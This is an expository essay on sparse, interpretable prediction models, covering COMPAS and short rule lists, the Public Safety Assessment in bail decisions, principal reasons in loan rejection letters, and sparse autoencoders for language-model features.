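Doctors could read the rule and see at once that something was wrong. The researchers decided against using the neural network, which had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody would notice. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that graphs risk for each input variable. The asthma pattern appeared again, and a doctor could see it and correct that part of the model.

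This is good evidence for readable models but weaker evidence for sparse ones. The later model used 46 input variables. A much shorter score might have left asthma out, and then nobody would have had a reason to ask about it. The pattern could still have affected the predictions through related variables, such as wheezing.

Doctors also could not tell from the readable rule how to treat anyone. Read as advice, a lower risk for patients with asthma suggests that they need less care, but they were doing well because they received more. The doctors recognised the error because they already knew how hospitals treated these patients. Someone without that knowledge could have read the rule just as easily and believed it.

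The two cases differ in whether the decision changes the outcome. Monitoring a patient for another 12 hours does not make a seizure more or less likely to begin, so the risk predicted by 2HELPS2B still holds when doctors act on it. But sending a patient with asthma home changes the treatment that the low predicted risk depended on. A score can therefore guide a decision such as how long to monitor, even if none of its variables is worth changing. A decision to withhold care also requires evidence about the effects of that care.

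## Sparse risk scores in courts

American judges and parole boards also use risk scores to help decide whether to release people before trial, how to sentence them and when to grant parole. The scores predict whether a person will miss a court date or commit another crime, and someone can lose their liberty because of a wrong prediction. Much of the argument about sparsity in this field concerns COMPAS, a long commercial questionnaire, because far shorter models predict about as accurately.

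### Two variables against 137

Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) says that COMPAS had assessed over a million people since 1998. COMPAS uses 137 items of information about each person to give a score from 1 to 10. Its owner, Equivant, does not publish the formula.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested COMPAS against 400 online workers, using the records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each worker read 50 short descriptions, each with seven facts such as age, sex and criminal record, and predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years. Dressel and Farid also fitted a logistic regression that used only age and number of previous convictions. It was right 67% of the time, as Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports, and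 more complicated models did no better.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used records from the same county to test CORELS, an algorithm that finds short lists of if-then rules. A typical list reads:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
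3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With the penalty used here, 0.005, a rule has to correct at least 31 of about 6,200 training cases to be included. As with RiskSLIM, the final result is provably optimal for the training data. The researchers ran it on ten overlapping portions of the data and got nearly the same rules each time.

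| Predictor | Information used | Accuracy in Broward County |
|---|---|---|
| Predict that nobody reoffends | none | 54% |
| Average online worker | seven facts | 62% |
| Pooled answers of 20 workers | seven facts | 67% |
| Logistic regression | age and previous convictions | 67% |
| CORELS | age, sex and prior offences | 66.5% |
| COMPAS | up to 137 items | 65% to 66% |

The samples differ slightly between studies, and differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

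### What equal accuracy establishes

These results are a good reason not to pay for a secret model in Broward County. Angelino and colleagues argue that it is unclear what value COMPAS adds when a transparent list does as well. But the contrast between two variables and 137 is somewhat exaggerated. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that relatively few of the answers COMPAS collects about people's changeable circumstances count towards its overall risk score. The rest may serve other purposes, such as choosing a treatment programme.

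None of the models is very accurate. About 46% of the people in Angelino and colleagues' data faced a new charge, so a prediction that no one would face one is correct about 54% of the time. The rule list's accuracy is only about 12 percentage points higher.

Two equally accurate models can also be wrong about different people, which is the Rashomon effect again. The pooled workers and COMPAS had about the same overall accuracy, but they agreed on only 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants. For the other 308, one prediction was right and the other wrong. Switching from COMPAS to the workers would therefore change the prediction for almost a third of the defendants, which could change who goes to jail.

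Accuracy on yes-or-no predictions can also hide the value of extra variables. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the Dartmouth experiment and got similar results, then tried three other sets of predictions. In one, only 11% of people were rearrested for a violent crime. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, which is no better than predicting that nobody will be rearrested. Online workers who received no feedback were right only 60% of the time, because they overestimated the risk.

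Lin and colleagues then gave both the workers and a logistic regression ten more facts about each person, including employment and drug use. The regression's yes-or-no accuracy hardly changed, because few people had a risk above 50% and the best answer was nearly always "no". But it became better at ranking people by risk, while the workers barely improved. In one dataset, the half that the regression ranked as riskiest included 80% of those who later returned to prison, compared with 58% for the workers. A county that can place only some people on a supervision programme needs this ranking, and a two-variable model could do it less well without the Broward comparison showing the difference.

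The short list made a racial disparity in errors easier to see. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted new charges more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. CORELS never used race, even when Angelino and colleagues allowed it to. Since the list contains only age, sex and prior offences, they could look for the cause in those variables, and they found that Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more recorded crimes (4.4 against 2.6). Readers can argue about whether a court should count these facts. But the list doesn't show how much the records reflect policing rather than behaviour, and a shorter model trained on the same records has the same problem.

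Angelino and colleagues also warn that their models are "predictive only" and that nobody should make policy from them, because they do not represent causes or how much harm different mistakes do. The rule list gives no reason to think that a longer jail sentence would make a 19-year-old man less likely to reoffend.

### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring system that many American courts use to help decide on release before trial. According to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, its developers used about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions. It has nine factors and produces three separate scores. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) explains that each factor earns points according to how strongly it is related to the outcome:

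| Factor | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | | 2 | |
| Current charge is violent | | | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge was pending at the time of the alleged offence | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1* | 1 | 1* |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1* | 1 | 1* |
| Earlier violent convictions | | 1, or 2 for three or more | 1, or 2 for three or more |
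| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2, or 4 for two or more | 1, or 2 for two or more | |
| Missed court date longer ago | 1 | | |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | | 2 | |

\* One point in total, even if the person has both kinds of conviction.

Software converts the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. The third total produces a warning flag if it reaches four.

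Suppose police arrest a 24-year-old man for shoplifting. He already has a charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, for which he spent a month in jail. He also missed a court date last year. His points for missing court are 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which convert to a 4 on the scale. His points for a new arrest are 3 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 7, which convert to a 5. He has two points for violence, which is too few for a flag.

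The judge needs a separate matrix to turn these scores into recommended release conditions. *How the PSA Works*, published by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which supports courts that use the tool, says that each area should develop its own. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the matrix recommended cash bail if either scale reached 5, or if the person had a violence flag or certain serious charges. Otherwise it recommended a signature bond, which lets people go home without paying a deposit. The matrix would therefore recommend cash bail for the man in the example, but with a cutoff of 6, the same scores would have led to a signature bond. The county has to choose that cutoff, just as hospitals have to choose how much risk of a missed seizure to accept.

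With one point fewer toward his new-arrest score, the man would drop to a 4 and get a signature bond. A difference in any one of four facts would have changed the recommendation: the pending charge, the conviction, the jail sentence or the missed court date. The decision sparsity is therefore one, and an explanation naming any of these facts would be short and true to the model. But he can't change any of them before the hearing.

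### What judges did with the scores

Dane County also held a randomised trial, which *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes as the first real-world field experiment of its kind. The judge received the PSA scores and recommendation for a randomly selected share of hearings and decided the rest without them. The latest analysis is by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. These figures come from their counts of interim data on 1,891 hearings:

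| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the PSA increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). It therefore changed some decisions, but the judge set cash bail about as often as before.

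Whether those changes were improvements depends on how each person would behave on a signature bond, which nobody can observe for people who got cash bail. The random split solves this problem because both groups should contain about the same number of people who would misbehave. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the judge gives 750 people in each a signature bond. Without the PSA, 150 of the 750 misbehave, and with it only 140 do, so the judge has made ten fewer mistaken releases. Ten more signature bonds have also gone to people who behave well, so ten fewer such people have received cash bail. That makes 20 fewer mistakes, even though the researchers never learn which of the people given cash bail would have behaved well.

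In the real data, the judge's error rate did not change. Perhaps the PSA gave the judge little new information, since decisions made without it already matched its recommendations in 70% of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that, for missed court dates and new violent crimes, following every recommendation would have led to significantly more mistakes than the judge made. The recommendations tended to set cash bail for people who would have behaved well. The matrix may be part of the cause, because the county could make the recommendations less harsh by moving its cutoff without changing the nine factors. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the trial data to look for better scoring and recommendation rules that are just as transparent.

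The trial compared a sparse score with no score, so we can't tell whether a longer score would have helped more. It does show that a judge can receive a short, fully published score, act on it in some cases, and make no fewer mistakes than without it.

Kentucky provides evidence over a longer period. A 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the state made risk assessments mandatory. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson attributed this to judges "going back to their prior ways". A study with a follow-up of only a few months would have greatly overestimated the lasting effect.

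Kentucky judges had seen risk scores before 2011. In June of that year, they also began to receive recommendations of leniency, but only for defendants whose scores were below a cutoff. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. Two defendants just on opposite sides of the cutoff could have almost the same risk, but the judge would receive a recommendation for only one of them. In these marginal cases, the recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. This increase is relative, so if judges had been lenient in half of such cases without the recommendation, they would be lenient in 65% to 70% with it.

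This is probably the best evidence from the courts about what makes a score actionable. The judges already had the prediction, and adding a recommendation changed their decisions. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame if someone they release commits a crime. Consistent with this explanation, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct. Neither effect depends on whether the judge understands the score.

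An earlier draft of Albright's paper also reports that lenient recommendations widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with the same risk score received lenient bail, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. The formula treated the two groups alike at a given score, so nobody could have found this problem by reading the formula.

Virginia judges used risk assessment when sentencing people for felonies. An early summary of the research by Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, reports that people who scored just above the cutoff for "low risk" were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail than people just below it. These two groups have nearly the same risk, so judges were responding to the label.

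In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime. Age is the clearest example. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gives them higher scores, but judges often treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old may fully accept the prediction and still think that someone so young deserves less punishment.

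*Judging Risk*, a separate study of Virginia, found that judges varied widely in how they used the tool and disagreed about whether it belonged in sentencing. A short score may be easy to read, but that doesn't resolve disagreements about the purpose of sentencing.

### What a judge can override

A judge can act on a score by following or overriding it. Overriding it improves decisions only if the judge knows something relevant that the score leaves out. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and seemed more likely to use private information and less likely to overreact to dramatic events.

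In Dane County, by contrast, following every recommendation would have produced more mistakes than the judge made. The results may differ because the two studies used different courts, algorithms and comparisons, and because the Dane County matrix recommended cash bail much more often than the judge set it.

Critics usually object that a short score omits circumstances a judge should weigh. The PSA records that the man in the example missed a court date, but not whether he was in hospital that day or ignored the summons. Nor does it record that he has since found a job or that his mother has offered to drive him to court. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) accepts that judges should weigh the scores alongside other information, and says that the tool does not replace their discretion.

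Adding all of this to the formula might not help. Holsinger and colleagues note that judges already deal with large amounts of information, much of it irrelevant or biasing, and that a checklist of relevant factors usually makes people's predictions more accurate. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, ten more relevant facts did not help lay people rank defendants. The results from the bail judges also suggest that most overrides do not make good use of whatever else the judge knows. A short score with room for exceptions therefore seems reasonable, provided judges record their reasons so others can check whether the exceptions were justified.

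Judges also need to know how large the risk is. MIT's *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools* (2017) objects that the PSA flags people as at risk of violence without giving the probability. A judge could easily assume that most flagged people will commit a violent crime, when the true share may be low. The seizure score 2HELPS2B is just as short but reports a percentage for each total, and the PSA could do the same without adding any factors.

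### Checking the score and arguing about it

A defence lawyer can do more with a short score than the defendant can. In the example, suppose a court had dismissed the pending charge before the shoplifting arrest, but the database still listed it. Removing the charge takes three points off the man's raw total for a new arrest, which lowers his scaled score from 5 to 3 and changes the recommendation to a signature bond. The lawyer can show this with only the table of points and the man's record.

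Such errors do happen. Angelino and colleagues mention a lawsuit over a miscalculated PSA score in a serious criminal case. These errors matter most near a cutoff, where one wrong point can change the recommendation. The Virginia results suggest that crossing a cutoff can determine whether someone goes to prison or goes home.

APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits courts from calculating the scores by hand, to avoid human error. That removes one of the usual arguments for small whole-number weights, that they are easy to add by hand, since software could add a hundred decimals just as quickly. But APPR also requires every report to show the person's results for all nine factors, and the arithmetic is simple so that people outside the court can check the score.

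A lawyer can correct a wrong answer on the COMPAS questionnaire but cannot work out how the correction affects the score. Many of the answers are also hard to verify, such as how often someone has barely enough money to get by. Rudin, Wang and Coker found people with long criminal records and surprisingly low COMPAS scores (*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, 2020). Because the formula is secret, the researchers could not tell whether these scores were mistakes. A mistakenly low score helps the defendant, who has no reason to report it, so only outsiders with access to the formula are likely to catch it.

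Rudin, Wang and Coker argue that the debate about COMPAS has focused too much on fairness, which people define in incompatible ways, and that the tool's lack of transparency is the more basic problem. Transparency makes the argument about fairness more specific. Anyone can see in the PSA table that a pending charge adds three points to the score for a new arrest, more than any other factor, even though the person has not been convicted of it. Someone who objects can ask for that factor to be removed and for researchers to measure how much accuracy the score would lose.

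This benefit depends on publication as well as sparsity, since a secret model with two variables would be harder to contest than a published one with 40. Publishing the formula is also not enough, because the decision depends on how people use it. Green argues in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* that these tools create many new places for discretion instead of removing it. In Dane County, someone had to choose the cutoffs, and the judge had to decide when to depart from them. To contest the whole process, a lawyer would need the nine factors, the matrix, and figures on how often judges override the matrix for different groups.

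### What a defendant can change

Most of the PSA's factors describe the past. The man in the example can keep his score from rising by attending every future hearing. Once his missed court date is two years old, it will count for one point instead of two on the scale for missing court, and for nothing on the scale for a new arrest. Neither helps him at a bail hearing this week, so he doesn't have the kind of recourse a loan applicant might have.

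Holsinger and colleagues object to short scores for this reason. They argue that a few largely fixed facts, such as age, sex and criminal history, are not enough to assess risk, and that probation officers also need to know about things that can change, such as unemployment, drug use and a person's friends. Longer tools record these, and officers can use this information to choose treatment or job training. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) goes further, arguing that courts should use risk assessment mainly to find out what would help a person, and that this requires methods designed to identify causes.

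A longer questionnaire may still give defendants nothing useful to change. COMPAS asks whether a defendant's parents were ever in jail and how old the defendant was when the parents separated. These questions count family misfortune against defendants, who had no control over it and cannot change it now.

Changeable factors also raise the problem of causation. Holsinger and colleagues cite studies in which people whose risk scores fell were less likely to be arrested again. But some of these people may have stopped drinking and found work because they had already decided to stop committing crimes. If so, we can learn little from their lower scores about what treatment would do for anyone else. Holsinger and colleagues also cite more relevant studies, in which officers identified such problems, tried to treat them, and reduced reoffending.

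A small step may help a defendant awaiting trial get to court. If he missed an earlier date because he could not get there, a ride to the next hearing could make him more likely to attend. It would not change his Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score, because transport is not one of the factors the PSA uses. If he forgot the date, he needs a reminder instead. A judge who sees only "missed court date in the past two years" can't tell which would help, but could find out by asking him.

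## Reasons given to rejected loan applicants

A rejected loan applicant can change something and apply again, whereas a defendant can do little about a risk score before a bail hearing. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, and the applicant usually receives them as a short list.

### A short list by design

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Amendments in 1976 added a duty to explain (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice giving the "principal reasons".

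The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the detailed rules, does not set a fixed number of reasons, but it states in its official guidance, *Comment for 1002.9*, that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It cites no evidence for that number. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) treats four as the maximum and notes that neither the law nor the regulation clearly defines a principal reason.

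A lender whose model uses 300 input variables can send a list of reasons as short as that of a lender whose model uses five, so applicants cannot infer the model's global sparsity from the length of the list.

The reasons can also be very brief. A lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", because the CFPB does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. But the listed reasons must be factors the model scored, and lenders may not leave out a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to list it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

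If the lender used a credit score in the decision, a separate law requires it to also list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. An applicant may therefore receive two short lists about two different models.

In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB issued circulars confirming that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It withdrew the circulars in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that the duty did not change.

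Colorado is extending similar duties to other automated decisions, including those about jobs, housing and insurance. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect in January 2027, requires companies to describe the decision and the technology's role in it within 30 days. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed that they also give the principal reasons. Byte Back (2026) reported that the draft would have ruled out vague references to "internal standards or policies". The department has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

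### How lenders choose the reasons

The CFPB allows a lender that uses a points table to give as its reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The average can be for all applicants or for those who barely passed.

For more complex models, lenders typically use feature attribution, as *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes. The lender calculates a SHAP or LIME score for each input variable and lists the variables with the highest scores in the letter to the applicant.

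*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair et al., 2022), a paper by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, presents a method for measuring how much each factor contributed to a rejection. The method compares the rejected applicant with an approved reference profile. It switches the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's and records how much each switch raises the predicted risk. A factor's contribution is its average effect over every possible order of switching. In one example, the length of the applicant's credit history accounts for about 60% of the difference in predicted risk, and recent credit inquiries for about 31%. These two reasons are short and describe the model accurately, but the applicant can do little about either except wait.

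The procedure can also leave out the most useful reason. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the risk score by four points, but only when they occur together, so removing either would lower the score by four. The procedure credits all four points to whichever factor it switches second, so each averages two. Both therefore rank below late payments and credit inquiries, which add three and 2.5 points whatever the other factors are.

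| Factor | Contribution under the procedure | Fall in risk score if this factor alone improves |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |

Suppose a lender's rejection letter gives two reasons, late payments and credit inquiries, and the applicant needs to lower their risk score by 3.5. Fixing either problem alone would not be enough. Paying down a credit card would be enough, but the letter does not mention it. In this case, a longer list would have been more useful.

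The choice of reference profile also matters. Nair and colleagues' illustration uses one that is favourable on every variable. Shanklin and colleagues argue for one close to the approval threshold, because applicants need to know where they fell short of qualifying rather than how they differ from an ideal customer.

### Scoring variables by whether a change would work

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, the last of whom also co-developed RiskSLIM, propose choosing reasons by what would happen if the applicant changed them. Their responsiveness score for an input variable is

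(feasible changes to that variable that lead to approval) / (all feasible changes to that variable)

A score of one means any feasible change would work, and zero means none would. When a variable has too many possible values to check, the researchers estimate the score from a random sample of changes.

In their example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor, who would be someone promising to repay the debt if the applicant could not. The model refuses the application. These are the feasible changes to a single variable:

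| Change | Loans | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repay one loan | 2 | no | approved |
| Repay two loans | 1 | no | refused |
| Repay all three loans | 0 | no | approved |
| Find a guarantor | 3 | yes | approved |

Two of the three possible changes to the number of loans lead to approval, so that variable scores 2/3. The only possible change to the guarantor variable leads to approval, so it scores 1. The applicant cannot change their age, so age scores 0.

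The researchers argue that if a letter does not say how much to change, listing the variables with the highest scores gives the applicant the best chance of success. This is true if applicants choose changes at random, but they are more likely to choose changes they can manage. Finding a guarantor has a perfect score, yet it may be impossible for someone with no relatives who could take on the debt. Cheon and colleagues suggest adjusting the scores for the difficulty of each change, which would require the lender to know something about the applicant's circumstances.

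The basic score also doesn't account for combinations of changes. The applicant in the first points table needed two changes to get the loan, so loan amount, housing and education would each have a responsiveness score of zero. For such cases, Cheon and colleagues suggest warning applicants not to assume they can treat each variable separately.

### An audit of three lending datasets

Cheon and colleagues tested the usual practice on three public datasets. They trained models to predict repayment, then listed up to four reasons for each applicant the models rejected. The FICO dataset contains applications for loans secured on homes, the German dataset dates from 1994, and Give Me Some Credit has about 120,000 cases.

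The results for logistic regression were as follows. The last two rows are calculated from the others:

| | FICO | German | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants who could succeed by changing one variable | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Refused applicants who needed several changes | 36.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| Refused applicants with no route to approval | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
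| SHAP lists with at least one responsive variable | 22.7% | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| LIME lists with at least one responsive variable | 7.3% | 8.3% | 34.5% |
| The same for SHAP, only among applicants with a one-variable route | 55% | 0% | 73% |
| The same for LIME, only among applicants with a one-variable route | 18% | 11% | 48% |

On the FICO data, 77.3% of SHAP lists and 92.7% of LIME lists contained no variable that the applicant could change on its own to get the loan. These figures include the 59% of refused applicants for whom no such variable existed, so it is fairer to judge the methods on the other 41%. For those applicants, SHAP listed such a variable only about 55% of the time (22.7/41.0) and LIME only about 18% (7.3/41.0).

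On the stricter figures, the 22.2% with no route to approval would still receive reasons if lenders sent every applicant a list. Cheon and colleagues call this "reasons without recourse". Some of the reasons would look changeable, such as the share of available credit in use, so these applicants might spend months paying down debt and be rejected again.

The audit underrates lists given to applicants who need to make several changes. It counts a list as a failure if no single change on it is enough, even if the list contains exactly the right combination. Such a list might still help, but the applicant would have to work out that the changes go together.

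The researchers' data preparation may also have made the lists look worse. They turned the original 23 FICO variables into 43 columns, many of which were yes-or-no questions such as whether the average account was at least five years old. Several of a list's four entries could therefore come from the same original variable. A lender that grouped related variables, as in the Wells Fargo procedure, would avoid this.

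The lender's choice of model also affects how many refused applicants have a route to approval. On the FICO data, XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, left 53.1% of them without one, compared with 22.2% for logistic regression. On the Give Me Some Credit data, a random forest left 0.2% without one.

Removing variables that nobody can change is a simple fix, and it improved the SHAP lists. Among applicants with a one-variable route, the filtered lists included a responsive variable for 72% in the FICO data, 47% in the German data and 92% in Give Me Some Credit. But only 0.2% of the filtered FICO lists consisted entirely of responsive variables, so an applicant would usually have to guess which of the four reasons to act on.

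Lists chosen by responsiveness contained only responsive variables. Leaving out the others made these lists shorter, with an average of 2.3 reasons instead of four on the FICO data. This does not show that shortening a list makes it more actionable. Cutting a SHAP list from four reasons to two could only reduce its chance of including a responsive variable.

These lists also score perfectly by definition, because the researchers used the same score to choose the variables and to judge them. No applicant read the lists, so the audit measures which actions would work on the model, not whether people would take them.

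### Direction and amount

Even naming a responsive variable may not be enough to guide an applicant. Cheon and colleagues studied 23,459 people refused by an XGBoost model on a version of Give Me Some Credit with variables such as income kept as exact numbers. For each person, the researchers tried 500 random changes to each changeable variable. If none led to approval, they could be 99% confident that no more than about 1% of the feasible changes to that variable would.

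One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them if they reduced this to below 50.4%, or to between 65.1% and 67.7%, but not to anything in between. Suppose their credit limit is $2,000, so they owe $1,980:

| Amount repaid | Share of credit in use | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $660 | 66% | approved |
| $880 | 55% | refused |
| $980 | 50% | approved |

A lender could truthfully give "credit utilization" as the reason in all these cases. But an applicant who repaid $880 would have good reason to feel cheated.

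The reasons given can also mislead applicants about which way to change a feature. Monthly income appeared in 48.1% of the SHAP lists, but changing it alone would have led to approval in only about a fifth of those cases. One applicant earned $4,100 a month and, with nothing else changed, could get the loan only if that income fell by at least $581. Anyone told that the reason was "income" would naturally try to earn more.

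Under the CFPB's guidance, a lender does not have to tell applicants which direction to change a variable or by how much. Cheon and colleagues therefore looked for variables that were responsive, kept working beyond some threshold, and moved in the direction people would expect. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists included at least one such variable, and no list consisted entirely of them.

The researchers suggest adding thresholds to the letter or training the model so that each variable always counts in the same direction. The second option removes the strange gaps themselves. Linear models already have this property, which is a better reason to use one here than its number of variables.

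### Which changes count as possible

A responsiveness score depends on what the researchers assume people can change. Some of their constraints are obvious. Age cannot fall, and the number of late payments must be a whole number. Other constraints link variables. For example, applicants get older as they build a longer credit history, so the method changes both variables before checking the prediction.

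Several of the constraints that Cheon and colleagues call indisputable in their audit are open to question. In the German data, they treated the amount and length of the loan as fixed, although many applicants could ask for a smaller or shorter one. Any SHAP list that included the loan amount as a reason would then get no credit for it, which may partly explain why SHAP scored zero on this dataset.

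The analysis of the FICO data treated past late payments as permanent but allowed the average age of accounts to rise to seven years or more. Some people counted as having no route to approval may therefore gain one when old late payments drop off their records, and a route that changes only one variable, such as average account age, may take years.

The scores are not always upper bounds, although the researchers also say they are, because real people face more constraints than the ones they included. If the applicant with three loans can afford to repay only one, the score for loans rises from 2/3 to 1, because the only remaining option works. A score of zero is more reliable, because if no change works when the researchers allow too many options, none will work when they allow fewer. Responsiveness scores are therefore better at identifying useless reasons than at ranking useful ones,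 provided the researchers have not ruled out something the applicant can do.

To find the remaining constraints, a lender could ask applicants what they can change, as Cheon and colleagues suggest. But the lender would also need to know how changing one variable affects the others, and the researchers acknowledge that such causal assumptions are hard to check for an individual.

### Approval without better odds of repayment

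The responsiveness score measures only the effect on the prediction. The applicant who needed to earn $581 less a month is an extreme case, because a pay cut would get the loan approved but presumably make it harder to repay.

An applicant might owe $1,980 on a credit card with a $2,000 limit. Repaying $980 lowers the share of credit in use from 99% to 50%. If the card company instead raises the limit to $4,000, the share falls to 49.5%, but the applicant still owes $1,980. The model would approve the loan in either case if nothing else changed. Both routes change one variable and lead to the same prediction, so neither sparsity nor responsiveness distinguishes them.

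The difference matters to the applicant, who may get a loan they cannot repay. It also matters to later applicants, because the lender may retrain the model once higher credit limits stop indicating lower risk, as with the automated GitHub activity described earlier. The audit's datasets record people at one point in time, so they cannot show whether anyone who made the suggested changes became more likely to repay.

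### Reasons that nobody can change

Recourse is only one purpose of an adverse action notice. Applicants also use the reasons to find mistakes, and lenders who have to give reasons may be less willing to discriminate. A reason that is useless for recourse can still be valuable for these purposes.

Suppose a credit file wrongly shows that someone was 90 days late with a payment. Cheon and colleagues' constraints treat that record as unchangeable, so it has a responsiveness score of zero and would not appear in their list. But if the lender gives late payments as the reason, the applicant will spot the error at once and can have it corrected, which is the quickest way to get the loan.

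Colorado's new law gives people the right to correct inaccurate personal data after an adverse automated decision, and to have a person review the decision where that is commercially reasonable. It does not require companies to correct predictions or scores, so applicants need to know which facts the lender used if they are to get any errors corrected.

A reason that an applicant cannot change, such as age, can reveal possible discrimination. Cheon and colleagues give an artificial example of a model that uses only age and savings. It approves people under 60 who have at least $60,000 in savings and refuses everyone aged 60 or over. A 62-year-old cannot get the loan by saving more, so giving savings as a reason would be misleading. The researchers suggest that in such cases the lender could withhold the explanation and notify the model's developers or a regulator. But then the applicant would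 not learn that age was the obstacle. Federal law limits how lenders may use age, so the applicant has good reason to ask whether this model's use of it is legal.

Congress expected the duty to explain to discourage discrimination, and Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* still lists this among the notice's purposes. A single letter is of limited use, however, because a lender could rely on a variable closely related to race without listing race, and an applicant cannot tell from one refusal whether the lender rejects one group more often than another. Cheon and colleagues argue that audits are better at finding discrimination. But the federal lending rules dropped the "effects test" in July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test, a practice could be unlawful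 because it had worse effects on one group, even if the lender did not intend them. Lenders still may not deliberately treat people differently because of a protected characteristic, and an honest list of reasons is most likely to reveal this kind of discrimination.

Cheon and colleagues write that lenders could readily use responsiveness scores in place of SHAP and LIME. That seems doubtful under the current rules, because lenders may not omit a principal reason just because the applicant cannot change it, or withhold the reasons from someone with no route to approval. But they could give the reasons first and then separately list any changes that would lead to approval. The letter would be longer, but the 62-year-old would learn both that age was the reason and that saving more would not help.

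## Tests of sparse features extracted from language models

The reasons in a lender's letter have ordinary names, such as age or late payments, but a language model contains only long lists of numbers. Researchers must find parts that a person could name before they can explain anything. Many use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rebuild a model's activations from a few learned features at a time. Researchers have recently tested whether keeping the number of active features low produces features that match anything the model uses.

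### Why researchers stopped reading single neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a series of layers. Neurons are units in these layers that each compute one number. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that neurons are not natural units for people to understand, because many respond to several unrelated things. In one early image model, for example, a neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

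Researchers usually explained this by superposition. A model that needs more concepts than it has neurons can represent each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions has a huge number of almost perpendicular directions, so concepts interfere little as long as only a few are present at once. But each neuron is then part of many patterns, so researchers can't tell from its activity alone which concept is present.

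Anthropic's researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which responded to things like DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

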